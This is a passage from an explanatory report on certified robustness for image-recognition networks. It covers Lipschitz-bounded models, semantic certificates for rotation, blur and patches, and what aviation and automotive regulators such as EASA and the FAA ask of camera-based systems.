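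Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed some that do, but for at least one design the bound gets worse as the input gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The two vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while the larger LipNeXt has about 26,000 times as many. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is around 60%, and the tools try to certify them against changes of one level in each pixel value. Smoothing works on full-size transformers but has to run them thousands of times per image.

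### How quickly the figures are improving

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of network size on a subset of ImageNet with 400 classes. They widened the network in four steps, each doubling the number of parameters, from about 64 million to 1 billion. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, with each step adding 1.6 to 2.0 points. Adding layers worked less well, and going from 64 to 128 layers left certified accuracy at about 27%.

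On all 1,000 classes, doubling the network from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at a radius of 1 and by 0.9 points at 36/255. If each further doubling also added 0.9 points at 36/255, reaching 50% certified accuracy at that radius would take about ten more doublings, or a network of roughly 2 trillion parameters. One doubling is weak evidence for a forecast, but it gives little reason to expect size alone to close the gap with ordinary classifiers.

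Adding training data may be a more efficient way to raise certified accuracy than enlarging the network. BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz-bounded network with 86 million parameters, went from 37.6% to 40.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at 36/255 when its developers added generated images. LipNeXt has more than twenty times as many parameters but scores only half a point higher than that. Hu and colleagues did not train LipNeXt with generated images on ImageNet, so the gains from data and size might add up.

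Most of the recent progress has been at small radii. On CIFAR-10 with generated images, the method behind BRONet reached 87.2% clean accuracy with 68 million parameters, and LipNeXt reached 92.7% with 512 million. Certified accuracy rose by 3.4 points at a radius of 36/255 and by 1.3 points at 108/255. Bigger networks have so far improved protection against larger changes much less than they have improved clean accuracy.

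Networks without certificates also need a lot of data and computation to become robust. According to Brau and colleagues, the network with 74% empirical robustness on CIFAR-10 was trained on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers fitted a trend that levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. Loose proofs cannot explain these requirements, because no proofs are involved, so much of the difficulty of certified robustness comes from learning to be robust at all.

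## Whether certificates cover weather, blur, viewpoint and physical objects

Certificates for ImageNet photographs usually have an ℓ2 radius of at most about 1, which covers a uniform brightening of two-thirds of a grey level. A camera records a far larger change when the sun comes out from behind a cloud. Measuring such everyday changes in ℓ2 distance helps show how much of ordinary driving a certificate covers.

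### The size of an ordinary change

Brightening every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 10 grey levels moves it an ℓ2 distance of

(10/255) × 388 ≈ 15,

where 388 is the square root of the number of values in the image.

Halving the contrast moves each value halfway towards the image's average. If the values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance is 0.5 × 0.25 × 388, or about 48.5. People would still recognise everything in both pictures. The table adds three more changes to the same image, assuming an average value of 0.45.

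| Change | ℓ2 distance | Largest change to one value |
|---|---|---|
| Brightening every value by 10 levels | 15 | 10 levels |
| A sticker of 32 by 32 pixels that changes each value under it by 100 levels | 22 | 100 levels |
| Moving the picture sideways by one pixel, if neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95 | 31 | Depends on the sharpest edge |
| Haze that replaces a fifth of every value with pale grey (0.8) | 33 | 41 levels |
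| Halving the contrast | 48.5 | 70 levels |

An ℓ∞ certificate handles brightness better, because a radius of 8 levels covers any uniform brightening of up to 8 levels. It doesn't cover the haze, the sticker or the halved contrast.

Certifying larger ℓ2 balls couldn't solve this, because a ball that includes the image at half contrast also includes every other image within 48.5. Replacing part of the picture with part of an unrelated photograph that has the same average and contrast typically changes each replaced value by √2 × 0.25, so the total distance reaches 48.5 when an eighth of the picture has been replaced. A pedestrian can easily fit in an eighth of the frame, so a network certified over the whole ball would have to give the same answer whether or not the pedestrian was there.

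### Does norm robustness help outside the ball?

A network that resists small pixel changes might also perform better in fog or with a new camera, even though no certificate covers those conditions. If training makes it less sensitive to faint patterns, it may rely more on shapes, which survive a change of weather. Mangal and colleagues cited studies in which this kind of training helped with natural distribution shift.

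Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran a large early test, with 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. For the natural shifts they used only unmodified photographs, including a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, objects in varied scenes, and video frames. More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, so the researchers fitted a curve to 78 ordinary models that predicts accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the old ones. They then calculated two figures for each technique:

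effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy predicted by the curve

relative robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy of the same model without the technique.

Effective robustness and relative robustness can have opposite signs. For example, suppose an ordinary network scores 76% on the old images and 60% on the new ones, and after robust training it scores 60% and 55%. If the curve predicts 45% on the new images for a network that scores 60% on the old ones, the robustly trained network has an effective robustness of +10 points. Its relative robustness is −5 points, because its score on the new images fell from 60% to 55%.

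Norm-robust networks followed this pattern on video. The test scored each classifier on the frame it handled worst among 20 neighbouring frames that look alike to people. On two video collections, the norm-robust networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But among networks with the common ResNet-50 design, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. The norm-robust networks' answers changed less from frame to frame, yet they were right less often on the worst frame, which matters more for a car.

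On the other natural shifts, most techniques gave no benefit. Only training on larger and more varied image collections helped on several shifts, and it didn't help reliably. Among the more accurate models, the gains in effective robustness on the new copy of ImageNet were about 1 to 2 points, while one network trained on 300 million extra images was slightly below the curve. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to software-made changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

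Later theory suggests that the effect can go either way. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analyse a classifier with two cues, one that always matches the label and one that usually does. In bird photographs, for example, the bird always matches the label, and the background usually does because waterbirds mostly appear over water. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of the training images and separates the classes more cleanly than the bird does (by 4 to 1 on the paper's measure). According to their formula, a classifier that gives both cues full weight labels 98.7% of birds correctly against the usual background and 9.0% against the other. Its average accuracy on the training images is 94%, compared with 84% for a classifier that looks only at the bird. On a test set where both backgrounds are equally common,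 the two-cue classifier's accuracy falls to 54%.

Training on attacked images changes how much a classifier relies on each cue. In the analysis, a large attack budget makes it rely more on whichever cue is easier, the background or the bird. Training with ℓ∞ attacks on moderately biased data reduced reliance on the background in a wide range of cases. Wang and colleagues checked this on artificial data with the same structure as their theory. That test doesn't show which case a set of driving images belongs to.

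In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers on photographs that a camera had recaptured from a screen or a print. For each classifier, they took the images it had originally labelled correctly, applied 18 software-made corruptions to each one, and selected the fifth of the images on which the right class received the lowest average probability. That fifth contained 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% of those under mild print recapture. Ranking the images by the classifier's ordinary confidence found 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would contain 20%. Software-made corruptions can therefore help engineers choose which images to test physically, but they can't replace the physical test, since more than half of the print failures were outside the selected fifth.

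None of these figures is specific to certified networks, so applying them to certificates is a guess. Accuracy still sets a rough limit, because a standard ResNet-50 labels 76% of ImageNet test photographs correctly and the LipNeXt network trained for a radius of 36/255 labels 57% correctly. Even if new conditions did not reduce LipNeXt's accuracy at all, the ResNet-50 would have to lose more than 19 points before LipNeXt became the better choice.

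### Describing a change with a few numbers

A semantic certificate covers the images that one named change can produce, however far they lie from the original. Brightness and contrast are the simplest case. Write the altered image as a·x + b, where a sets the contrast and b the brightness. If a may range from 0.5 to 1 and b from 0 to 0.25, the certifier has to cover a region with only two dimensions. The halved contrast is inside it, at a distance of 48.5 from the original, and the picture with an added pedestrian is not. (A complete treatment also has to handle values that reach pure black or white and stop there.)

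Large networks are still hard to certify over such a small region. In *Enhancing Certifiable Semantic Robustness via Robust Pruning of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute this to over-parameterization (the networks have many more parameters than the task needs), and they remove some of the parameters.

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio make the weights change linearly with the strength of the blur, and they treat sharpening and camera shake the same way. For example, if a pixel has the value 200 and its neighbourhood averages 110, then at strength t, between 0 for no blur and 1 for full blur, the pixel becomes 200 − 90t. Because every pixel's value changes linearly with t, the certifier can describe all the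 blurred images exactly using only t.

Rotation is harder because the pixel values follow curves as the image turns. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a tool for handling rotation. The researchers work at the aircraft maker Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and want to verify networks that find the runway during landing.

For each position in the rotated picture, a formula finds the matching point in the original and mixes the nearest pixels. As the angle θ grows, that point slides across the original, and the value rises and falls with whatever it passes over. Super-DeepG traps this curve between two straight lines:

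A·θ + B ≤ value at angle θ ≤ A′·θ + B′.

To find the lower line, the tool computes the picture at a few sample angles and fits a line that stays below all the samples. The curve may still dip under the line between them. The tool therefore divides the range of angles into N equal parts, measures the gap between curve and line in the middle of each part, and calculates a limit L on how fast the gap can change. It then moves the line down far enough to allow for the worst possible dip. The allowance for what happens between measurements is

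L × (width of the range) / 2N.

If the range is 1 degree, divided into 250 parts, and the gap changes by at most 50 levels per degree, this comes to 0.1 of a level. The upper line works the same way, and ordinary bound propagation carries both lines through the network.

The lines fit a short stretch of curve much better than a long one, so users of the tool split a wide range into pieces and certify each separately. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, pieces of 6 degrees gave a certified accuracy of 86%. Pieces of 1 degree gave 98%, the same as the network's clean accuracy, and took 0.4 seconds per image.

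Super-DeepG reached a certified accuracy of 65% on CIFAR-10 for rotations of up to 10 degrees, against a clean accuracy of 74%. Both percentages come from the first 100 test images, so Hoeffding's inequality allows a sampling error of almost 14 points. A 10-degree rotation moves the image's corners by about four pixels, which puts the rotated image far outside any certified norm ball. Super-DeepG took 1.9 seconds per image, while its predecessor, which doesn't use a graphics processor, took 40 minutes.

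The results get worse quickly as images become more varied. For a Tiny ImageNet network with no special training, Super-DeepG certified 18% of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees. Networks can also be trained for certification. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) says that earlier verifiers whose guarantees were certain rather than statistical were too slow to use in training, and introduces a faster one. In the Super-DeepG tests, a Tiny ImageNet network trained with that method had 26% clean accuracy and 13% certified accuracy at 5 degrees.

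All of these networks are classifiers. A runway detector also outputs the runway's position, which should change when the picture rotates, so a certificate can't just require the output to stay the same. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues leave detection to future work.

### When the camera itself moves

When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift more than distant ones, and surfaces come into view that the original picture doesn't show. Rotating a stored picture doesn't reproduce these changes.

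For a flat surface, the effect of moving the camera still has an exact formula, called a homography, which maps one view of the surface onto another. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses it to calculate pixel values directly from the camera's position and angle, and bounds them with straight lines much as Super-DeepG does. A runway is nearly flat, and applying the method to a runway classifier exposed weaknesses to camera movement that an airport engineer could act on. According to the paper, robustness to camera motion is important for many uses of vision networks but remains an open problem.

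Certifying robustness to camera movement takes more information when the scene has depth. One approach smooths over camera positions instead of pixels, but it requires a dense three-dimensional model of the scene, which a car on an unfamiliar street doesn't have. The verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes MetaRoom, a camera-motion test based on an indoor scene, with images of 32 by 56 pixels and tiny camera movements.

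*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) limits how far a robot's guiding camera can shift along and turn about each of three axes. For each starting situation, the evaluation draws one random camera position and angle within those limits and keeps them fixed throughout the run. The guarantee is statistical and holds only if future camera positions and angles follow the same distribution.

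A proof about every position would take far more computation. Super-DeepG divided the 20-degree range for CIFAR-10 into 20 pieces and spent about 0.1 seconds on each. Dividing six ranges into 20 pieces each would produce 20⁶, or 64 million, combinations. At 0.1 seconds per combination, one small image would take about 70 days.

### Changes that nobody has listed

Semantic certificates don't combine automatically. A network may have one certificate for rotations of up to 10 degrees and another for brightening of up to 20 levels. Neither covers a picture that is both rotated and brightened, because each certificate covers only one kind of change. An engineer has to certify the combination as a new change with two parameters, and bad weather combines many changes.

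Even when a change is on the list, the real version may differ from its formula. The haze in the table replaces the same share of every pixel, whereas real fog hides a distant lorry more than a nearby one. A certificate for uniform haze therefore wouldn't cover most real fog. Descriptions of rain on the lens or snow over lane markings can be inaccurate in the same way. The proof misses real cases if a description is too narrow, but a description that is too broad includes pictures in which the right answer has changed. The proof then fails because the system's answer should change too.

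Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, tries to learn the change from examples instead of writing a formula for it by hand. A generative network takes an image and a few numbers and outputs the image with the change applied. The solver treats this generator and the classifier as one network and tries to prove that the predicted class stays the same for all values of those numbers within a small ball.

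Many generators contain S-shaped functions, which standard solvers approximate loosely. The method starts with a rough approximation and refines it only where it produces a false counterexample.

A learned generator might render snow more realistically than a formula does, but the proof covers only the snow the generator can produce. If the training examples contained no snow stuck to a road sign, the generator may never produce any. Errors in the generator therefore become errors in the specification. Engineers can look for these errors by comparing generated images with real ones, but this is an ordinary test on a sample, so the evidence that the certificate applies to real roads is only as strong as that test.

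### Stickers, patches and other small objects

A sticker or a leaf on the lens completely changes a small area of the picture and leaves the rest unchanged. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes printed patches and stickers as among the most common physical attacks in research on vision systems. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers only 2% of a 224 by 224 image but can move it an ℓ2 distance of up to 55.

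Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) use this in *PatchCleanser*, which works with any image classifier. They cover parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, and compare the classifier's answers. The masks overlap so that, wherever the patch is, at least one of them hides it entirely. For a patch with sides of P pixels, masks with sides of M pixels and a step of s pixels from one mask to the next, this requires

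P ≤ M − s + 1.

For a 32-pixel patch, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough, arranged in a six-by-six grid with each shifted at most 33 pixels from the next.

The system classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels match, it outputs that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If one of these copies keeps its label under every second mask, the system outputs that label. If none does, it outputs the majority label.

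Before deployment, developers certify a test image by checking that the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly under every possible pair of masks, which takes up to 666 checks for 36 masks. If all the checks succeed, no patch of the stated size can make the system mislabel that image, whatever the patch looks like. One of the masks hides the patch, and under that mask the classifier gives the correct label, with or without a second mask. If the labels under all 36 first masks agree, they must therefore be correct. If they disagree, a copy with a wrong label cannot keep it under every second mask, because one of those masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. The copy whose first mask hides the patch keeps the correct label under every second mask, so the system outputs that label even if most of the first labels were wrong.

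Against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, PatchCleanser reached a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 62.1%. It lowers clean accuracy by about 1% and takes roughly 40 times the computation of a single classification, since the first round alone runs the classifier 36 times. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is lower, at 41.2% for an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, even though a patch can change an image by almost 400 times that distance. PatchCleanser does better because it can use a much more accurate classifier and relies on the change staying in one place. Its certificate also covers accidental changes, such as a leaf or a splash of mud, as long as they fit within the square.

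*CertVLA* (2026) applies the idea to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A defended success means the robot completes its task using the masked images. A certified success also requires every action to pass a consistency test, with a threshold set from calibration data. A single failed check removes the certificate for the whole task, so certified success is closer to a claim about a working system than a certificate for one photograph is.

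For a patch 38 pixels wide, using more and smaller masks raised certified success for both robot models tested but required more computation. Larger masks lowered both kinds of success because they hid more of what the robot needed to see. Designing for larger patches also lowered both, even with masks of the same size.

On a road, the size of the patch in the image also depends on distance. Suppose a 20-centimetre sticker on a 60-centimetre-wide sign appears 10 pixels wide from 40 metres away. The sign is then 30 pixels wide, so at least one of PatchCleanser's masks hides it completely, and the classifier can't be expected to recognise it. At 10 metres the sticker is 40 pixels wide and exceeds the certified size. The certificate could hold only between about 37 and 12.5 metres from the sign, a stretch that a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers in less than two seconds.

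## What builders and regulators of deployed perception systems rely on

If robustness certificates have made perception systems safer, someone outside the laboratory, such as a manufacturer applying for approval or a regulator granting it, should have relied on one. No deployed camera system is publicly known to do so. This is limited evidence that certificates go unused, because companies rarely publish what they show to regulators, and a team could run a certifier on every new version of its network without telling anyone.

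Academic reviews can't show whether manufacturers use certificates internally. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa narrowed 916 papers from four digital libraries to 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025. They list limited real-world validation among the field's persistent problems. But they excluded cybersecurity papers and everything outside the peer-reviewed literature, so they would have missed such internal use.

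Regulators and standards bodies publish what they ask for, and a few companies have described the evidence a regulator accepted. These documents can show whether a builder must supply a robustness certificate, but not whether any builder has used one privately.

### Learning assurance in Europe

Aviation has the most detailed public rules. Engineers give each piece of aircraft software an assurance level based on how much harm its failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and levels B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor effects. Developers have to produce more evidence for higher levels.

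For conventional software, much of that evidence consists of tracing code back to written requirements and running tests that exercise all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that this fails for neural networks because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, and one test case can exercise every neuron.

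EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for learning assurance. The developer has to show with adequate confidence that any errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the trained network meets its requirements, works on new data and is robust. To do this, the developer defines the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work), collects data that represent it, and tests the network on independent data. The developer also has to show that the network behaves the same way once it is transferred to the aircraft's computer.

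Robustness certificates could support two of the things EASA wants from developers, which are evidence that a network withstands small disturbances of its input and a quantified limit on how much worse it may perform on new data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers typically combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, which can include robustness guarantees. EASA is also exploring formal methods, mathematical proof techniques such as those behind certificates, as an acceptable way to comply. A certificate could therefore help a developer's case, but EASA does not require one.

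Aviation documents often call local robustness "stability". In an outline of the industry's draft standard, Cofer uses "robustness" for a network's response to inputs near the edge of its operational design domain. An aviation engineer who reports a robustness test may therefore mean a test of landing in the worst permitted visibility, rather than a test of perturbations within a norm ball.

For now, EASA will accept only networks that are below levels A and B and were trained offline on labelled examples. It also will not lower a network's level merely because the network is part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the exclusion to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques, and expect EASA to revisit it as techniques improve.

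A proof would be most valuable where the allowed failure rate is too low to verify by testing. Designers of large aircraft, for example, usually have to show that a catastrophic failure is likely less than once in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. A proof that covered every situation the system could meet might replace much of that testing. A norm certificate couldn't replace it, because it doesn't limit how often the network misreads an unaltered image of a runway.

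EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover AI systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

### What EASA's own projects found

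EASA studied formal methods with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace in a project called ForMuLA, whose report came out in April 2023. Collins had a commercial interest in the outcome. According to Cofer, the company's goals included getting formal methods proposed as a way to meet EASA's objectives and positioning itself as a technical leader in the area.

The test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. The engineers checked whether a small disturbance in the sensor readings could greatly change the estimate (stability) and whether the estimate always moved in the right direction (monotonicity). More wear, for example, should never lengthen the predicted life. Proving such properties for all possible inputs was impractical, so Collins engineers working on a network of this kind proved them around the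 points of the test dataset and used simulation to search for counterexamples.

EASA's summary of the *IPC Project ForMuLA* report concludes that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle models with high-dimensional inputs. The project's bearing estimator does not test that limit as a camera-based system would.

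MLEAP, a larger two-year project that EASA launched in May 2022, included harder cases. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis studied speech recognition for air traffic control, a camera system that finds damage on parked aircraft, and networks for collision avoidance. The table gives part of the assessment in *MLEAP Final Report*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues.

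| Task | Field trials and expert judgement | Statistical tests | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that the trained network is stable | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Exploring rare and extreme cases | Only for specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Useful alongside statistics |
| Finding which states the system can reach | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Scaling up | Needs people | Possible through sampling | Possible only locally |

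Galibert and colleagues found that most of the tools were still academic, although a few industrial ones were appearing, and that most verifiable properties were local. They recommend combining all three approaches.

The limit EASA requests on errors with new data has the same problem of scale. The project's limits were precise for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep ones, so a builder of a camera system can't simply replace a weak robustness certificate with a strong guarantee about new data. EASA (2024) said it would use the project's results in its rulemaking and its work on the industry standard.

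### A cruise-level adviser in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications instead of general guidance. When a product has a novel feature that existing rules don't cover, the FAA and the applicant agree on what evidence is suitable and record this in an issue paper.

Collins used this route for a compact neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D. Kyle Ford of Collins explained on a conference panel, described in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), that the function wasn't a new capability. The company wanted to test the approval process itself, and it worked with the FAA for more than a year.

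Bezzecchi and colleagues describe three parts of Collins's submission. The first covered the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. The second covered the training data, their source and how the engineers trained the network. The third gave test results for accuracy, reliability and the requirements of the advisory function. The FAA approved an issue paper that accepts this kind of evidence and applies to several of the agency's equipment standards.

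The list does not include formal analysis. Collins may have supplied some, since the paper only summarises the submission, but the omission is informative because Cofer, who co-wrote the paper, has long worked on formal verification. The omission also fits Cofer's 2023 statement that level D evidence comes from black-box testing of the software against its requirements. Such tests reveal very little about unintended functions.

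Collins was capable of going further and proving a limit on a network's error. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (November 2025), Clavière presented a proof method for an avionics network with a few well-defined inputs, but did not say whether this network was the cruise-level adviser. The method divides the input space into regions and uses a solver to try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where the proof fails, engineers obtain more data for that region, divide it further and try again. If every region passes, the error limit holds for all permitted inputs, including those that no test covered.

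This proves accuracy, which a robustness certificate does not. It requires a function that gives the right answer and few enough inputs to divide up. Splitting each of five inputs into 20 parts gives 3.2 million regions, but splitting each brightness value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph into two parts gives 2 to the power 150,528 regions.

Even with few inputs, engineers have to describe the permitted region accurately. If they set a separate range for each input, the region includes combinations that never occur, such as an altitude and an air pressure that don't belong together, and a network can fail verification on inputs it would never receive. Liu approximates the operational design domain in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains a given set of points, which verification tools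 can use directly. For a camera, the operational design domain is usually a description such as "daylight, light rain, paved runway", and nobody knows how to express that as a shape in the space of pixel values.

The FAA expects developers to provide specific evidence about six characteristics: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, its expected error, the confidence in its output, the completeness of its data, and its sensitivity. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes, so a Lipschitz bound would be a natural way to report it. A developer could also measure it by altering test inputs and recording how the output changes, which is much easier for a large network.

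### PilotEye and the unfinished standard

The best-known attempt to certify a camera system for civil aircraft is PilotEye, which the Swiss company Daedalean developed with the American avionics maker Avidyne. The system searches the sky for gliders, birds, parachutes and other traffic, and warns the pilot. The companies aim to certify it at design assurance level C.

In June 2025, AIN's sponsored article *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* said certification was expected at the end of that year. Daedalean had passed two of four audits. In October, AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* still reported two audits passed, with the third due to start that summer, and said that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. The drone maker Destinus had meanwhile agreed to buy Daedalean.

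Neither article mentions robustness certificates. Daedalean's chief executive emphasised that the networks no longer change after training and always give the same output for the same input. Such a network can still give a completely different answer when one pixel changes. *CoDANN II*, an earlier joint report by EASA and Daedalean, includes the detection of unfamiliar inputs in safety assessment.

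PilotEye's task would also be awkward for a norm certificate. The system can recognise an object from only a few pixels. Suppose a distant glider covers four pixels and differs from the sky behind it by 20 levels in each of three colours. The pictures with and without the glider are then

√12 × 20/255 ≈ 0.27

apart in ℓ2 distance. As with the distant speed limit sign, no detector can tell the two pictures apart and have certificates for both beyond half that distance. A larger certified radius would make the detector blind to the objects that it exists to find.

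The industry's own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also unfinished. A joint committee that the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE created in 2019 is writing it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported in August that the first SAE ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, and gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

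The first issue will stop at level C, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. It also leaves information security to a separate group. Deliberate attacks on a camera are a security matter, so the first issue largely excludes the threat that researchers usually cite to justify norm certificates. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process and gives too little attention to the network that finally flies. A certificate is evidence about the network itself, so it might suit the FAA's approach better than the draft's, provided it covered something the FAA wanted to know.

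### Cars, medical images and the AI Act

American carmakers do not need federal approval to sell a vehicle. They declare that it meets federal safety standards, which include no test for the neural networks in a driving system. The most informative public documents are therefore those that companies release voluntarily.

In 2023 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published an account of its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo's combines analysis of hardware and software hazards with tests of how the car behaves in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. As one benchmark, the company compares the car's responses to possible collisions with those of a modelled human driver who is sober and always watching the road. The argument concerns the vehicle's behaviour, so a certified radius for a single network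 has no obvious role in it.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case and lists many hazards and weaknesses that the case should address. Developers choose their own methods. ISO/PAS 8800, a more recent specification for AI in road vehicles, covers safety requirements for AI components, the quality of their data, and the argument that connects the evidence. It is one of the few standards that recommend formal methods for high-risk systems, but developers can decline the recommendation and explain why.

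The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 is devoted to proofs of robustness. It describes how to choose and apply formal methods to show that a neural network has a stated property over a stated set of inputs, and how to report the resulting certificate. It doesn't specify which products need a certificate or how large the certified radius should be.

The AI Act might have created such a demand. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its cybersecurity clause lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers should address where appropriate. But Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues point out in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that the robustness duty has no metrics or thresholds, and that the Act leaves the technical detail to later standards. They found that Europe had adopted only one international standard on robustness, Part 1 of the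 24029 series, a general overview of methods for neural networks. Part 3 should add tests and metrics. The Act also works indirectly for cars and aircraft, because the EU has to write its requirements into the separate laws for those products.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a general standard is not enough, because an assessor first has to decide which aspect of performance should stay stable under which changes. A hospital scanning system has to cope with different machines and patients of different sizes, while a driving system may also face attackers. Nobody can derive a pixel radius from the phrase "appropriate level of robustness" without making those decisions.

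The US Food and Drug Administration clears most medical imaging software without requiring a robustness certificate. It compares the software with a product already on the market, and the manufacturer typically reports how many cases of disease the software finds and how many false alarms it raises on a set of collected images.

### What builders use instead

The most common evidence is performance on test data that match the operational design domain. On the panel that Evans describes, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby said that an aircraft developer has to show that its data cover the weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft will meet. Another speaker recalled flying more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a detection system. If a developer kept back 17,000 independent encounters for testing and the system missed none, the 95% upper confidence limit on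 its miss rate would be about 1 in 5,700.

That figure holds only if the test encounters resemble future ones, and there is no good way to check this. Galibert and colleagues reviewed more than 80 references and tried several methods for judging whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the methods measured either property directly, and all needed expert interpretation. The usual alternative to a certificate is therefore also weakly supported, although it at least concerns the conditions in which the system will work.

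Redundant sensors make a system less dependent on any one network. If an ordinary camera and an infrared camera each miss one object in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. But suppose thick fog is present 1% of the time and makes each sensor miss 5% of objects, compared with 0.05% in clear air. Each sensor still misses about one object in 1,000 overall, but both now miss the same object about once in 40,000. Redundancy also makes an attack harder, since a sticker that fools a camera won't necessarily fool a radar.

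Run-time monitors check a system while it operates. In a collision-avoidance demonstration that Cofer describes, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route around another aircraft, and a monitor predicted where each route would lead and chose between them. The engineers also tested the system with a deliberately defective network. Engineers can build the monitor and the backup planner as conventional software, and if both are sound, the aircraft can stay safe whatever the network does.

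This works well for planning because the monitor has independent information. In that demonstration, the other aircraft broadcast its position by radio. PilotEye is meant to detect gliders and birds that broadcast nothing, so a monitor for it would have no broadcast position to check against.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use the known shape of a runway to check a neural network's output. The network finds points such as the runway's corners in the camera image and estimates how uncertain each position is. A solver calculates the aircraft position and angle that best fit those points, then calculates where the points should appear in the image. A large mismatch between the detected and calculated points suggests that the network has made a mistake. Satellite navigation receivers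 detect faulty satellites in much the same way.

Four corners give eight coordinates. The aircraft's position and orientation account for six, which leaves two for the check. The monitor divides each mismatch by its expected uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up. If the errors follow a bell curve of the predicted width, the total exceeds 9.2 in only 1% of images, so an engineer could reject any image above that value. However, if a mistake moves all four corners exactly as a different viewpoint would, no mismatch remains, and neither the monitor nor a robustness certificate would catch it.

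Simulation lets developers try situations that are too rare or dangerous to test in the real world, and gradual release limits the harm from whatever they missed. The FAA plans to begin with advisory functions at level D and sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as places to gain experience. Joby uses neural networks for only three functions in its autonomous flight system and conventional methods for the rest. Durand said that a failing network should trigger an alert and a switch to a safe mode.

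### Why so few builders use certificates

One explanation is that the methods are too weak. The regulators' own projects, ForMuLA and MLEAP, both found that formal methods had trouble with large inputs. Valentin and colleagues cite the same problem with formal verification, and note that searches for failures in simulation were an important part of the safety case for the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. Certified networks also lose so much accuracy on photographs that adopting one might make a product less safe.

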